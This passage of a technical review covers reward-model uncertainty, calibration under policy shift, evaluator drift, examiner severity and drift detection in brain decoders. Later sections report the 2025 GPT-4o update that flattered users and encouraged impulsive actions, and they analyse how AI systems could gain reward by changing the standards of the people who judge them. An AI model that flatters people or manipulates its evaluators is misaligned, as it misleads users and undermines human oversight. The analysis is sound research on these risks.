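reward = −b · log(average of e^(−r/b)),

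where r is a member's score and b is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. When b is very large, the formula gives the mean. As b approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, it simplifies to

reward = μ − v / (2b).

For the five scores above and b = 0.5, the full formula gives 0.51 and the simplified one gives 0.5. With b = 0.1, the full formula gives −0.04, but the simplified one gives −1.5, far below any member's score. Variance estimates are also unreliable in small ensembles. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

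Pan and colleagues reduce a reply's influence on training instead of subtracting from its score. They estimate how much of the variation in a group of scores reflects real differences in quality (the signal) and how much reflects errors in scoring (the noise). They then multiply each reply's effect on the policy by

signal variance / (signal variance + the reply's noise variance).

In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long, repetitive one scores 20 by mistake. The group's average score is 9, so ordinary training slightly discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one. The new weight removes most of that encouragement if the model is uncertain about the bad answer. But the formula still compares each score with the plain average, which the mistaken 20 has raised, so the good answer remains below average.

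Developers can also penalize uncertainty without training the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) samples several answers, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

### How well the penalties work

According to Hahami and colleagues, the early ensemble papers from 2023 found that cautious rules for combining scores made the policy exploit the reward model less, but that ensemble members can share the same faults. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

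In the more recent PURM experiments, Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its replies with GPT-4o's. The untrained policy won 14.6% of these comparisons. The table shows the highest win rate with each reward model and the number of training steps needed to reach it.

| Reward model | Highest win rate | Steps to reach it |
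|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five-model ensemble, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five-model ensemble, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five-model ensemble, mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed overoptimization but barely improved the best result, if at all, and they needed about five times the computing resources of a single model. PURM delayed overoptimization and improved the best result. These figures have no margins of error, so the small differences between the ensembles and the ordinary model may be due to chance. PURM also needed a penalty of the right size. With no penalty, it did about as well as the ordinary model, and with a penalty five times larger than the one that worked, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

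Another test checked whether each method was more uncertain about unfamiliar material. PURM was more uncertain about mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than about ordinary chat, but the ensemble was about equally uncertain about all of them.

This doesn't make distributional models the best choice everywhere. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian model and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and none was consistently best. The choice of starting language model mattered more, and methods that kept this model frozen did much better when it had already been trained to judge replies. Larger models tended to be more overconfident. The comparison didn't include training a policy.

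Pan and colleagues tested only fixed datasets too, although they also say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking. They checked whether each model's predictions were better on the half of the replies where its uncertainty was lowest. On three datasets, their method reached an R² of 0.543, 0.794 and 0.985 on this half, while an ensemble reached 0.395, 0.632 and 0.881. A model with no measure of uncertainty, tested on a random half, reached 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850.

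Other studies measure calibration error directly. They group predictions of similar size, compare each group's average prediction with how often the event happened, and average the gaps. The error in *RewardUQ* was below 10 percentage points. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a model to predict a distribution over quality levels, which reduced the error from 26.7 to 10.6 points, and a further training method reduced it to 5.2. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared five methods, and PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the lowest error.

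A low calibration error doesn't show that a model is useful, however. If the order of the two replies is random, a model that gives 50% for every pair has no calibration error, but its predictions don't help identify the better reply. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. On pairs where people choose the better reply 80% of the time, a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25, while one that correctly gives the better reply 80% scores 0.16.

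### Calibration as the policy changes

A reward model can be well calibrated on a fixed dataset and still fail during training, when the policy starts producing new kinds of replies. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this failure directly while training a small language model to solve mathematics problems.

Their reward came from a 27-billion-parameter model that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. They asked it the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to reduce bias from the order. They then corrected the average, p, with

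reward = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + c).

They fitted a and c on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept both fixed during training. The fitted values were 1.036 and −0.556, so an initial estimate of 80% became a reward of 0.71.

The researchers compared the rewards with the true results on all 25,600 answers that the policy produced over 100 training steps. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge built on the same language model and corrected in the same way but without the special training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the reward.

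The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with the correct answers. With the second judge it reached 75.5%, which is too close to 76.8% to show that better calibration produced a better policy. With random rewards it reached 72.8%. Each result comes from one training run.

Calibration was worse when training used only problems that the original policy usually failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The correction had been fitted on a mix of easier and harder problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found a similar bias in models that grade each step of a solution, which overestimated how often weaker language models would succeed. Recalibration removed most of this bias.

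Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment used a fixed answer key, so the correct answers stayed the same throughout training, however much the policy changed. The experiment therefore tests calibration under policy shift but not under evaluator drift. Reweighting old data does not account for evaluator drift either, because it requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes.

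### Why ensembles miss evaluator drift

Suppose last year evaluators chose reply A over reply B 80% of the time, and developers trained five reward models on thousands of their comparisons. The models predict that evaluators will choose A 79%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 81% of the time. But the evaluators' priorities have changed since last year, and they now choose A only 60% of the time.

The five models agree almost perfectly, so the penalty for disagreement is close to zero, even though the margin should have fallen from 1.39 to 0.41. Training more models on the same labels wouldn't reveal the error, and adding more labels from last year would make the models agree even more closely on 80%. Their agreement shows that there was enough data from last year, but it isn't evidence about this year's evaluators.

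A Bayesian model has the same problem, because the matrix H counts comparisons without recording their dates. A distributional model trained on last year's labels learns that evaluators split 80 to 20, as they did then. An ensemble would reveal the change if some members had learned only from last year's labels and others only from this year's, since the first group would predict 80% and the second 60%. But this requires new labels, and averaging the two groups' predictions would give 70%, which is still wrong.

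In Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's experiment with simulated changes in users' ratings, the model that never updated had a calibration error of 0.37 when half of the users had reversed their preferences and 0.42 when three quarters had. Most of its predictions were between 0.9 and 1.0, although the replies it chose received an average rating of about 0.55. Models that kept updating on new ratings, including one that did not use uncertainty, had errors below 0.03.

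They also tested three reward models with other ways of representing uncertainty or differences between users. With preferences reversed for half of the users, these models earned average rewards between 0.544 and 0.554, barely better than the 0.542 from choosing at random. The models weren't designed for changing preferences, and parts of them stayed frozen after the initial training.

### Uncertainty that grows with time

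One remedy is to increase the uncertainty as the labels age. Mark Glickman's Glicko system, which rates chess players, does this for people who haven't played recently. It gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, RD, which measures how uncertain the rating is. After t periods without a game, the new deviation is

RD(new) = min(√(RD(old)² + c²t), 350),

where 350 is the deviation of a newcomer and c sets how quickly old results lose their value. If c is 34.6, a well-known player with a deviation of 50 becomes as uncertain as a newcomer after about 100 periods. New games bring the deviation back down.

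The formula treats a player's skill as a random walk, in which a small random change occurs in every period. The changes may go in either direction, so the best estimate of the skill stays the same while its variance grows by c² per period. Glicko is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers could apply the same rule to the weights in a reward model:

variance of each weight = its variance at the last label + c²t.

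Suppose that a reward model has learned weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity from old labels, with little uncertainty, and that c² is 0.01 per week. After 25 weeks, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5. Reply A, which is one point more accurate and one point less brief than reply B, still has an expected margin of 0.5. But the range within two standard deviations of that margin is now −0.9 to 1.9, which corresponds to a chance of between 29% and 87% that evaluators prefer A. If the evaluators have swapped their weights, the true chance is 38%, which falls within this range. The model's best guess stays close to 62%, so this method can warn developers about drift without correcting it.

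The warning is still useful in training. A policy that keeps trading brevity for accuracy gains 0.5 points per trade under the old weights, while the variance of its total score grows with the square of the number of trades. If b is 1, the penalized reward for n trades is

0.5n − c²t · n².

After 5 weeks without new labels, this is highest at five trades, and after 25 weeks it is highest at one. The older the labels, the sooner training stops exploiting them. This works because the uncertainty is in the weights. If developers added the same uncertainty to every reply's score, they would lower all the scores equally and the policy wouldn't change. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and isn't an experimental result.

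The uncertainty can grow without any new labels, but someone has to choose c. Estimating c requires comparisons from at least two periods, preferably by the same evaluators on the same items. If c is too small, the model will be overconfident when people change. If it is too large, training will ignore good labels.

This rule, like a discount on old labels, treats every weight alike, including those that haven't changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared PEARL, their system for selective forgetting, with other ways to restore uncertainty. Unlike a training penalty, all of these methods add a bonus for uncertain replies, because trying such a reply reveals what users now think of it. The table shows average rewards when half the users had reversed their preferences.

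| How uncertainty grows back | Average reward |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0.616 |
| By 0.1% per interaction, for everything | 0.614 |
| By 1% per interaction, for everything | 0.581 |
| Complete reset when average errors are large | 0.621 |
| Only for features involved in unusually large errors (PEARL) | 0.641 |

Steadily increasing all uncertainty either made no difference or made the results worse. Targeting the increase at errors worked better, but it requires new ratings that expose those errors. Its advantage also nearly disappeared when preferences changed over several rounds instead of all at once, with scores of 0.641 for targeted increases and 0.639 for no increase.

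### Adjusting the error level as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts a model's stated uncertainty according to its recent mistakes. For each case, the model gives a set of plausible outcomes. The developer chooses an acceptable long-run error rate, α, and after each outcome the method updates the error level it uses for the next set:

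α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the true outcome was outside the set and 0 if it was inside, and γ controls how fast the method adjusts. A lower α(t) produces larger sets, which are more likely to contain the true outcome. If the target error rate is 20% and γ is 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so four successes balance one miss.

In the earlier example, a reward model gives A an 80% chance for a group of pairs. With a 20% target for misses, the model can name A alone as the plausible choice, since evaluators used to choose B only 20% of the time. After the change they choose B 40% of the time, so misses double and the method lowers its error level. It then starts to give "A or B" for some pairs, which can't be a miss. It settles at giving both answers for about half the pairs, because a 40% miss rate on the other half is 20% overall.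 Training can ignore the pairs with both answers, or developers can send them to people.

The method makes no assumption about how evaluators change. After T labels, the actual error rate is guaranteed to lie within

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. In this example, that is 3.4 percentage points after 500 labels but 34 points after 50, so the guarantee means little for a project that collects few labels. It also concerns only the average. The model could be right about nearly all simple questions and wrong about most difficult ones and still meet its target.

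Every update requires a new label from a current evaluator. The labelled pairs must also resemble those that the reward model is scoring in training, or the error rate won't be accurate for the replies being scored. Pan and colleagues used adaptive conformal inference as a baseline. On the half of the replies about which it was most certain, it had a higher R² than an ensemble on all three datasets but also larger average errors, and it did worse than their own method on every measure. The datasets were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well adaptive conformal inference tracks changes in the people giving feedback.

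### Correcting probabilities with a few labels

Developers can also use new labels to correct the probabilities without changing the rest of the reward model. This takes far fewer labels than retraining because it involves estimating only one or two numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Li and Yang that as few as 50 labels can restore most of the lost calibration. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests on programming problems, refitting the correction on 100 labels cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

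If the overall frequency of an outcome changes, the usual correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). That amount is the log-odds of the new frequency minus the log-odds of the old one. For example, rejections on Chatbot Arena rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, so the correction adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, and a predicted 50% chance of rejection becomes 62%. The correction is exact only if people reject the same kinds of replies as before, just more often.

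A change in priorities needs more than rescaling. Suppose half the pairs trade accuracy against brevity, and in the other half one reply is a point better on both. After evaluators swap their weights, they choose the more accurate reply in the first group 38% of the time, down from 62%, but still choose the better reply in the second group 82% of the time. If developers multiply all the old margins by one number, the best fit is about 0.72. The model then predicts 59% for the first group, so it still expects evaluators to prefer the more accurate reply. It predicts 75% for the second group, where its original prediction of 82% was correct.

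### Confidence in brain decoders

A decoder's confidence can also stay high when its output is wrong. Suppose the preferred directions of all the neurons a decoder uses rotate by 45°. The decoded movement is then as strong as before but points 45° off. If the decoder chooses among eight targets in a circle, it will pick the target next to the right one, with the same confidence it used to have in the right one. A loss of signal is easier to recognize because it weakens the decoded movement, which lowers the confidence.

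Confidence estimates may not transfer between people either: PRI-T's confidence weights helped T5 but made the results worse for T11.

Decoders have an advantage in collecting outcomes, because a person who confirms or corrects a decoded sentence during ordinary use provides the feedback that adaptive conformal inference needs. The man with ALS who spoke through his implant at home for 19 months averaged over 300 sentences a day. If he had confirmed or corrected each one, he would have supplied 500 outcomes in less than two days.

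## How much evaluators change, and which changes a reward model should follow

Discounting old labels and letting uncertainty grow between labels work well only if their rates match how fast evaluators change. Developers also have to decide which changes a reward model should follow.

### How often people reverse a difficult choice

*Moral Change or Noise?* asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and sessions were about 45 hours apart. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and sometimes with the two patients' sides swapped, so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all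 five, which took a little over eight days.

On average, people gave an answer different from their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who picks the same patient 80% of the time departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ 32% of the time. Even someone who decides by flipping a coin will seem to have a usual answer, and over ten repeats would depart from it only about 38% of the time.

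The researchers also looked for changes in priorities. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models of the same person agreed about random pairs of patients. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was −0.12, so the time between sessions accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in agreement.

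Less stable evaluators were harder to predict. The researchers compared 153 people who were below the median on both kinds of stability with 147 who were above it on both. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was only 5 points. However, the single model made more errors than the personal models in every group.

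The researchers then trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the unstable group, error grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. For models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies that error rose only from about 27% on the tenth later question to 31% on the 200th in the unstable group, and from about 15% to 17% in the stable group. Most of the difference between the groups was there from the start, which suggests that inconsistency was a bigger problem than drift, at least over eight days.

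In the unstable group, the total change in people's priorities rose with each session, with a correlation of 0.74, but this doesn't necessarily mean there was much more drift. The total adds up the changes between successive sessions, so it can't fall. It would rise even for someone with fixed priorities who answered inconsistently, because each session's model would come out slightly different.

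### Why models of the same person disagree

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the larger one, 52 people made similar choices about which patient should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They gave something other than their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs of patients, and at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs.

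The researchers also simulated a person who followed a strict rule without mistakes. Models fitted to different sessions of this simulated person agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for a real person. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could therefore come from fitting each one to only 60 answers. Decoders fitted to only one of T5's sessions had the same problem.

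The simulated person was perfectly consistent as well as unchanging, so a real person whose priorities stayed fixed but who wavered on close cases would also score below 89%. The remaining gap therefore doesn't show that people changed how they decided, though Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they did.

A better comparison would be between two models of the same person, each fitted to half of one session, because the difference between them would include the person's ordinary inconsistency.

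### Separating noise from drift

Repeating questions tests for drift more directly. A session in the larger kidney study took about 22 minutes, and people's priorities are unlikely to change in that time, so reversals within a session measure noise. Any extra reversals between sessions measure drift. The study repeated questions both within and between sessions, but the researchers pooled the results, so its 6–20% reversal rate doesn't show how much was drift.

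Suppose that people give different answers to the same pair 12% of the time within a session and 15% of the time across sessions. It would be a mistake to say that 15% of their judgments drifted. If w is the reversal rate within a session, c is the rate across sessions and d is the share of underlying judgments that really reversed, then

c = (1 − d)·w + d·(1 − w).

The first part covers judgments that stayed the same, where noise alone produces a reversal. The second covers judgments that changed, where the two answers differ unless noise hides the change. Solving for d gives

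d = (c − w) / (1 − 2w) = 0.03 / 0.76, or about 4%.

Even this 4% is hard to measure. If 400 people each answer six such pairs, then repeat them once in the same session and once in a later one, the estimate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. With 50 people, the margin is about 7 points, which is too wide to distinguish 4% from zero. The real margins would be wider, because these calculations treat every answer as independent, and answers from the same person usually aren't.

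People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which lowers the reversal rate within a session and makes drift look larger than it is. A passing mood can also look like drift, because someone who is irritable on Tuesday may answer differently than on Monday and return to normal on Wednesday. Longer gaps between sessions help distinguish moods from drift. If the reversal rate is 15% after two days and still 15% after eight, the extra reversals are probably temporary, but if it rises to 19%, at least some of the change is lasting.

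The reversal rate also depends on which pairs evaluators compare. In the accuracy and brevity example, an evaluator with the old weights picks the more accurate reply 62% of the time, so two answers in one session differ 47% of the time. After the evaluator swaps the weights, an old answer and a new one differ 53% of the time. A complete change of priorities adds only 6 percentage points to the reversal rate because answers on close pairs are already noisy. If the replies differ by three points on each quality instead of one, the rate is 30% within a session and 70% across the change. The best anchor items are therefore pairs that are easy to judge under both the old and new priorities but have opposite answers.

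### Examiners who become stricter or more lenient

Exam boards have long dealt with a simpler kind of drift, in which examiners become more severe or more lenient as they mark. They commonly estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each mark as the joint result of the candidate, the question and the examiner. A slightly simplified version of the formula in *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* is

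log(P(x) / P(x − 1)) = B − D − C − F(x).

P(x) is the probability of mark x, B is the candidate's ability, D is the difficulty of the question, C is the examiner's severity, and F(x) is how hard it is to get mark x rather than the mark below. Suppose B − D − F(x) is 1 and the examiner is of average severity, so C is 0. Of the candidates who get either mark x or the mark below, 73% get mark x. If the examiner's severity rises to 0.5, 62% do.

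Researchers track drift by giving each examiner a separate value of C for each day or month. They also need several examiners to mark the same scripts, because otherwise they can't tell whether low marks come from a stricter examiner or a weaker group of candidates.

With few marks per day, the daily estimates are noisy. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* reduces this noise by assuming that each day's severity is close to the previous day's. Severity then follows a random walk, as skill does in the Glicko system, except that each examiner has their own rate of change. In simulations with two examiners per essay, this lowered the typical error in estimated severity from 0.40 to 0.28. The model also fit real marks better, using data from ten people who scored 134 essays over four days.

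Studies of real examinations regularly find drift in how examiners mark. In *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park (2011) followed the same examiners month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, and found that their marking changed. Park also describes earlier studies that found changes in severity over seven days of marking, over a month and between grading periods.

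However, the effect on results can be very small. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge studied drift in a large school testing program in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (2019). According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay markers became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's overall score was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

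Clinical examinations give more reason for concern. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* analysed five rounds of a high-stakes test with 12 stations and found that candidates scored earlier appeared to get an advantage. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested whether estimates of examiners' severity from one period could correct marks on the US medical licensing examination in later months. The corrections became much less useful over time, and in some cases may have done more harm than good. A developer who measures each evaluator's severity once and corrects for it indefinitely runs the same risk.

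Drift in severity matters less for a reward model trained on comparisons, because it usually cancels out. Similarly, in Park's simulated examinations, changes in severity barely affected how accurately candidates were classified. Changes in discrimination, meaning how well examiners tell better work from worse, had a larger effect. Evaluators with lower discrimination give noisier comparisons.

These studies provide much less evidence about changes in what examiners value, which would reverse a reward model's rankings. Examiners also work from a scoring guide, which presumably limits such changes. Evaluators who choose the reply they prefer are freer to drift.

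### When the evaluators are different people

A reward model's labels can change even if nobody's opinions do, because evaluators join and leave. Suppose half of a team gives more weight to accuracy and half to brevity, and together they choose the more accurate reply in a typical pair 50% of the time. If turnover leaves 20% of the team in the accuracy group and 80% in the brevity group, the rate falls to 43%.

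New labels would reflect this change, and discounting old ones would help the model follow it, but the developers may never have decided that brevity should matter more. If they still want both groups to count equally, they can weight each label from the accuracy group by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each label from the brevity group by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This restores the original balance without discarding any labels, but it requires a record of who gave each one.

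Replacing an evaluator matters more when evaluators differ more. *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency* analysed marks from 325 examiners for a European diploma in anaesthesiology and intensive care between 2021 and 2023. The standard deviation of examiners' leniency was 0.42, compared with 1.13 for candidates' ability. Two examiners picked at random would typically differ by about 0.59, enough to raise a candidate's chance of getting the higher of two marks from 50% to 64%.

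In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, while models of the same person in two sessions agreed 80% of the time. This gap probably understates the effect of replacing someone, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but the models of the same person to only one session each. With equal amounts of data, the models of different people would probably have agreed less.

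### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a reward signal added for this update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and it believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

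A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a change can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a plain one on the main signal and one point higher in user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering reply loses by 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, even though neither group of judges has changed its scores.

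This was therefore a change in who was judging and in what situation, rather than evaluator drift. A user who taps a thumbs-up is reacting to one reply mid-conversation and may not yet know whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Fresh feedback didn't prevent the mistake. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and most other test results also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Retraining more often on the same kind of rating would have pushed the model further in the same direction.

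OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### The latest judgment, the earlier one or the considered one

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. No amount of data about Alice's preferences settles which instruction the assistant should follow.

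The usual argument for following the latest judgment is that people have a right to change their minds and have to live with the result. Newer judgments can also be better informed, as when the developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* revised their criteria after seeing more outputs. Giving older labels less weight builds a preference for newer judgments into training.

A reward model might follow the earlier judgment because people sometimes make a decision in order to bind themselves later, as Alice did. An earlier judgment also predates any pressure from the system. But if the model always follows the earlier judgment, nobody can correct that judgment later.

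The kidney study shows why neither rule works for everyone. In two of its four groups, people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them and less on the others. *Moral Change or Noise?* offers two explanations, both of which would produce the same pattern of choices. These people may have become tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case their later answers are better. Other participants kept using many features and changing their answers, and some may not have had a settled preference yet.

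A third option is to follow the judgment people make after reflection. The case for this is strongest when the stakes are high, since few people would want a passing mood to decide who gets a kidney. This option is also the hardest to put into practice. Asking people to confirm their choices evidently doesn't produce much reflection. When Boerstler and colleagues did this in their larger experiment, participants went back to change a choice less than 2% of the time, even on pairs where they often chose differently in another session.

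Time spent on a decision isn't a reliable sign of a considered judgment either. In the same experiment, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. People probably take longer when the options are close, so keeping only the slow answers could select the least stable ones.

Developers could also ask people to explain their standards. Participants who completed all five sessions of the larger kidney study rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers reported that more features mattered than they had actually used. Their explanations may describe what they think should count rather than what affected their choices. Someone still has to decide whether the model should learn the standards people report or the ones their choices reflect.

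As a practical compromise, developers can ask evaluators to reflect only when they reverse an earlier choice, showing them both answers and asking which one stands and why. At a reversal rate of 15%, this adds 150 follow-up questions per 1,000 repeated comparisons. The reasons could help distinguish a change in standards from a mistake, although some people will defend their first answer just to appear consistent.

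### Systems that change the people who judge them

The choice is harder when the AI system itself caused the change. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which a person's standards, θ, can change at every step, partly because of what the system does. If the system earns whatever reward the person would give at the time, its total is

r(a₁; θ₁) + r(a₂; θ₂) + r(a₃; θ₃) + …,

where a₁ is the system's first action and θ₁ is the person's standard when it happens. The system can raise this total by acting in ways that the person likes, or by changing the person's standards so that they like what it does.

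In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives every later one +100. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, showing him the theories breaks even over two steps and gains 100 over three. With a long enough horizon, converting him earns the most reward.

Following Bob's initial standards prevents this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Initial standards can also lead to outcomes that people come to hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become one, but he then dislikes the life and rates it −10 at every step.

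Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and find a weakness in each.

| Standards that the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's standards at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their final standards | Ignores their earlier objections to being influenced |
| Their initial standards | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
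| Those they would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that path |
| Their current ones, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Their current ones, one step ahead only | Limits ability and can still reward clickbait |
| One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| All the standards they might come to hold, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

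These results come from simplified models, not measurements of people. They show that a rule can reward influence, but not how often real systems exert it.

### Whether tracking drift rewards influence

The example of Bob suggests that whether regular retraining is dangerous depends on how the training works. The danger is that a reward model that keeps up with people's standards could reward a system for changing them.

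Suppose developers train a reward model on Bob's current judgments, freeze it, train the policy against it and only then collect new judgments. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns −100 at every step of the first round, because the frozen model still reflects his original judgments. The policy therefore learns not to show him conspiracy theories. When the developers return, Bob's standards have not changed, and the second round gives the same result. The policy is not rewarded in one round for changing the reward model in the next, so retraining does not by itself create an incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

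A policy has an incentive to influence its evaluators when a single training run covers both the influence and the approval that follows from it. A recommender system trained to maximize a user's clicks over many visits has this incentive, because its earlier recommendations can change what the user clicks on later. A developer would create the same problem by updating a reward model from live feedback during training and training the policy to maximize total reward over the whole period.

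Even frozen reward models leave two risks. First, if Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, the next reward model will learn his new standards, and the policy will start catering to them. Carroll and colleagues point out that more retraining may not undo this, because Bob will keep saying that he likes what he sees. Second, developers can create the incentive to change users themselves. If they try several policies on real users for a month and keep the one with the best ratings at the end, they may select one that changed its users, even though no policy was rewarded for doing so.

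Influence can also happen within a single judgment, without any drift. Evaluators usually rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides its weaknesses can affect the rating it gets. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain some sycophantic and deceptive behaviour in language models. The GPT-4o update fits that description better than it fits the example of Bob, because OpenAI's account doesn't show that users' standards changed.

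Developers can find out whether a system is changing its users by comparing them with similar people who don't use it. Suppose users go from choosing the more agreeable of two replies 50% of the time to choosing it 65% of the time, while non-users go from 50% to 53%. If the groups were otherwise alike, using the system accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. The comparison works best if developers assign people to the groups at random, because people who enjoy flattery may be more likely to keep using a flattering system.

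A difference between the groups still wouldn't show that the change was bad. Voters on Chatbot Arena rejected more replies from unchanged models in 2024 than in 2023. Better replies from other AI systems may have raised their standards, but few people would want a reward model to return to the old ones. A tutoring system is also supposed to change what its students can recognize as a good answer. Developers can ask people whether they endorse such a change in themselves, but Bob would endorse his too. His earlier objection is also evidence, which is a reason to keep old labels even when the reward model no longer trains on them.

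## Whether drift can be detected without asking people again

Repeating questions costs money, and recalibrating a decoder interrupts the person who depends on it. An automatic warning when either was needed would save much of this effort. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) describes such a warning for decoders that control a cursor. The method, MINDFUL, compares recent brain activity with activity from a time when the decoder worked well. Once it is running, it doesn't need to know where the user wants the cursor to go.

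### How MINDFUL measures change

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a reference period soon after the decoder goes into use, and keep only the moments when the cursor was heading within 4° of the target.
2. Describe each 20-millisecond moment by nine numbers. Five summarize the activity on all the channels, and four give the decoder's horizontal and vertical velocity at that moment and the one before.
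3. Take the latest 60 seconds and calculate how far the distribution of these numbers has moved from the reference. Then slide the window forward by one second and repeat.

The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the reference distribution and Q is the recent one, then

D = average of log(P(x) / Q(x)) over values x drawn from P.

D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as values that were common in the reference period become rare. For a single number that follows a bell curve, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀ in the reference period and μ₁ and s₁ in the latest minute, this works out as

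D = ½ · [s₀²/s₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/s₁² − 1 + log(s₁²/s₀²)].

Suppose the reference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean moves to 1 and the standard deviation stays the same, D is 0.5. If the mean stays at 0 but the signal weakens and its standard deviation halves, D is 0.81.

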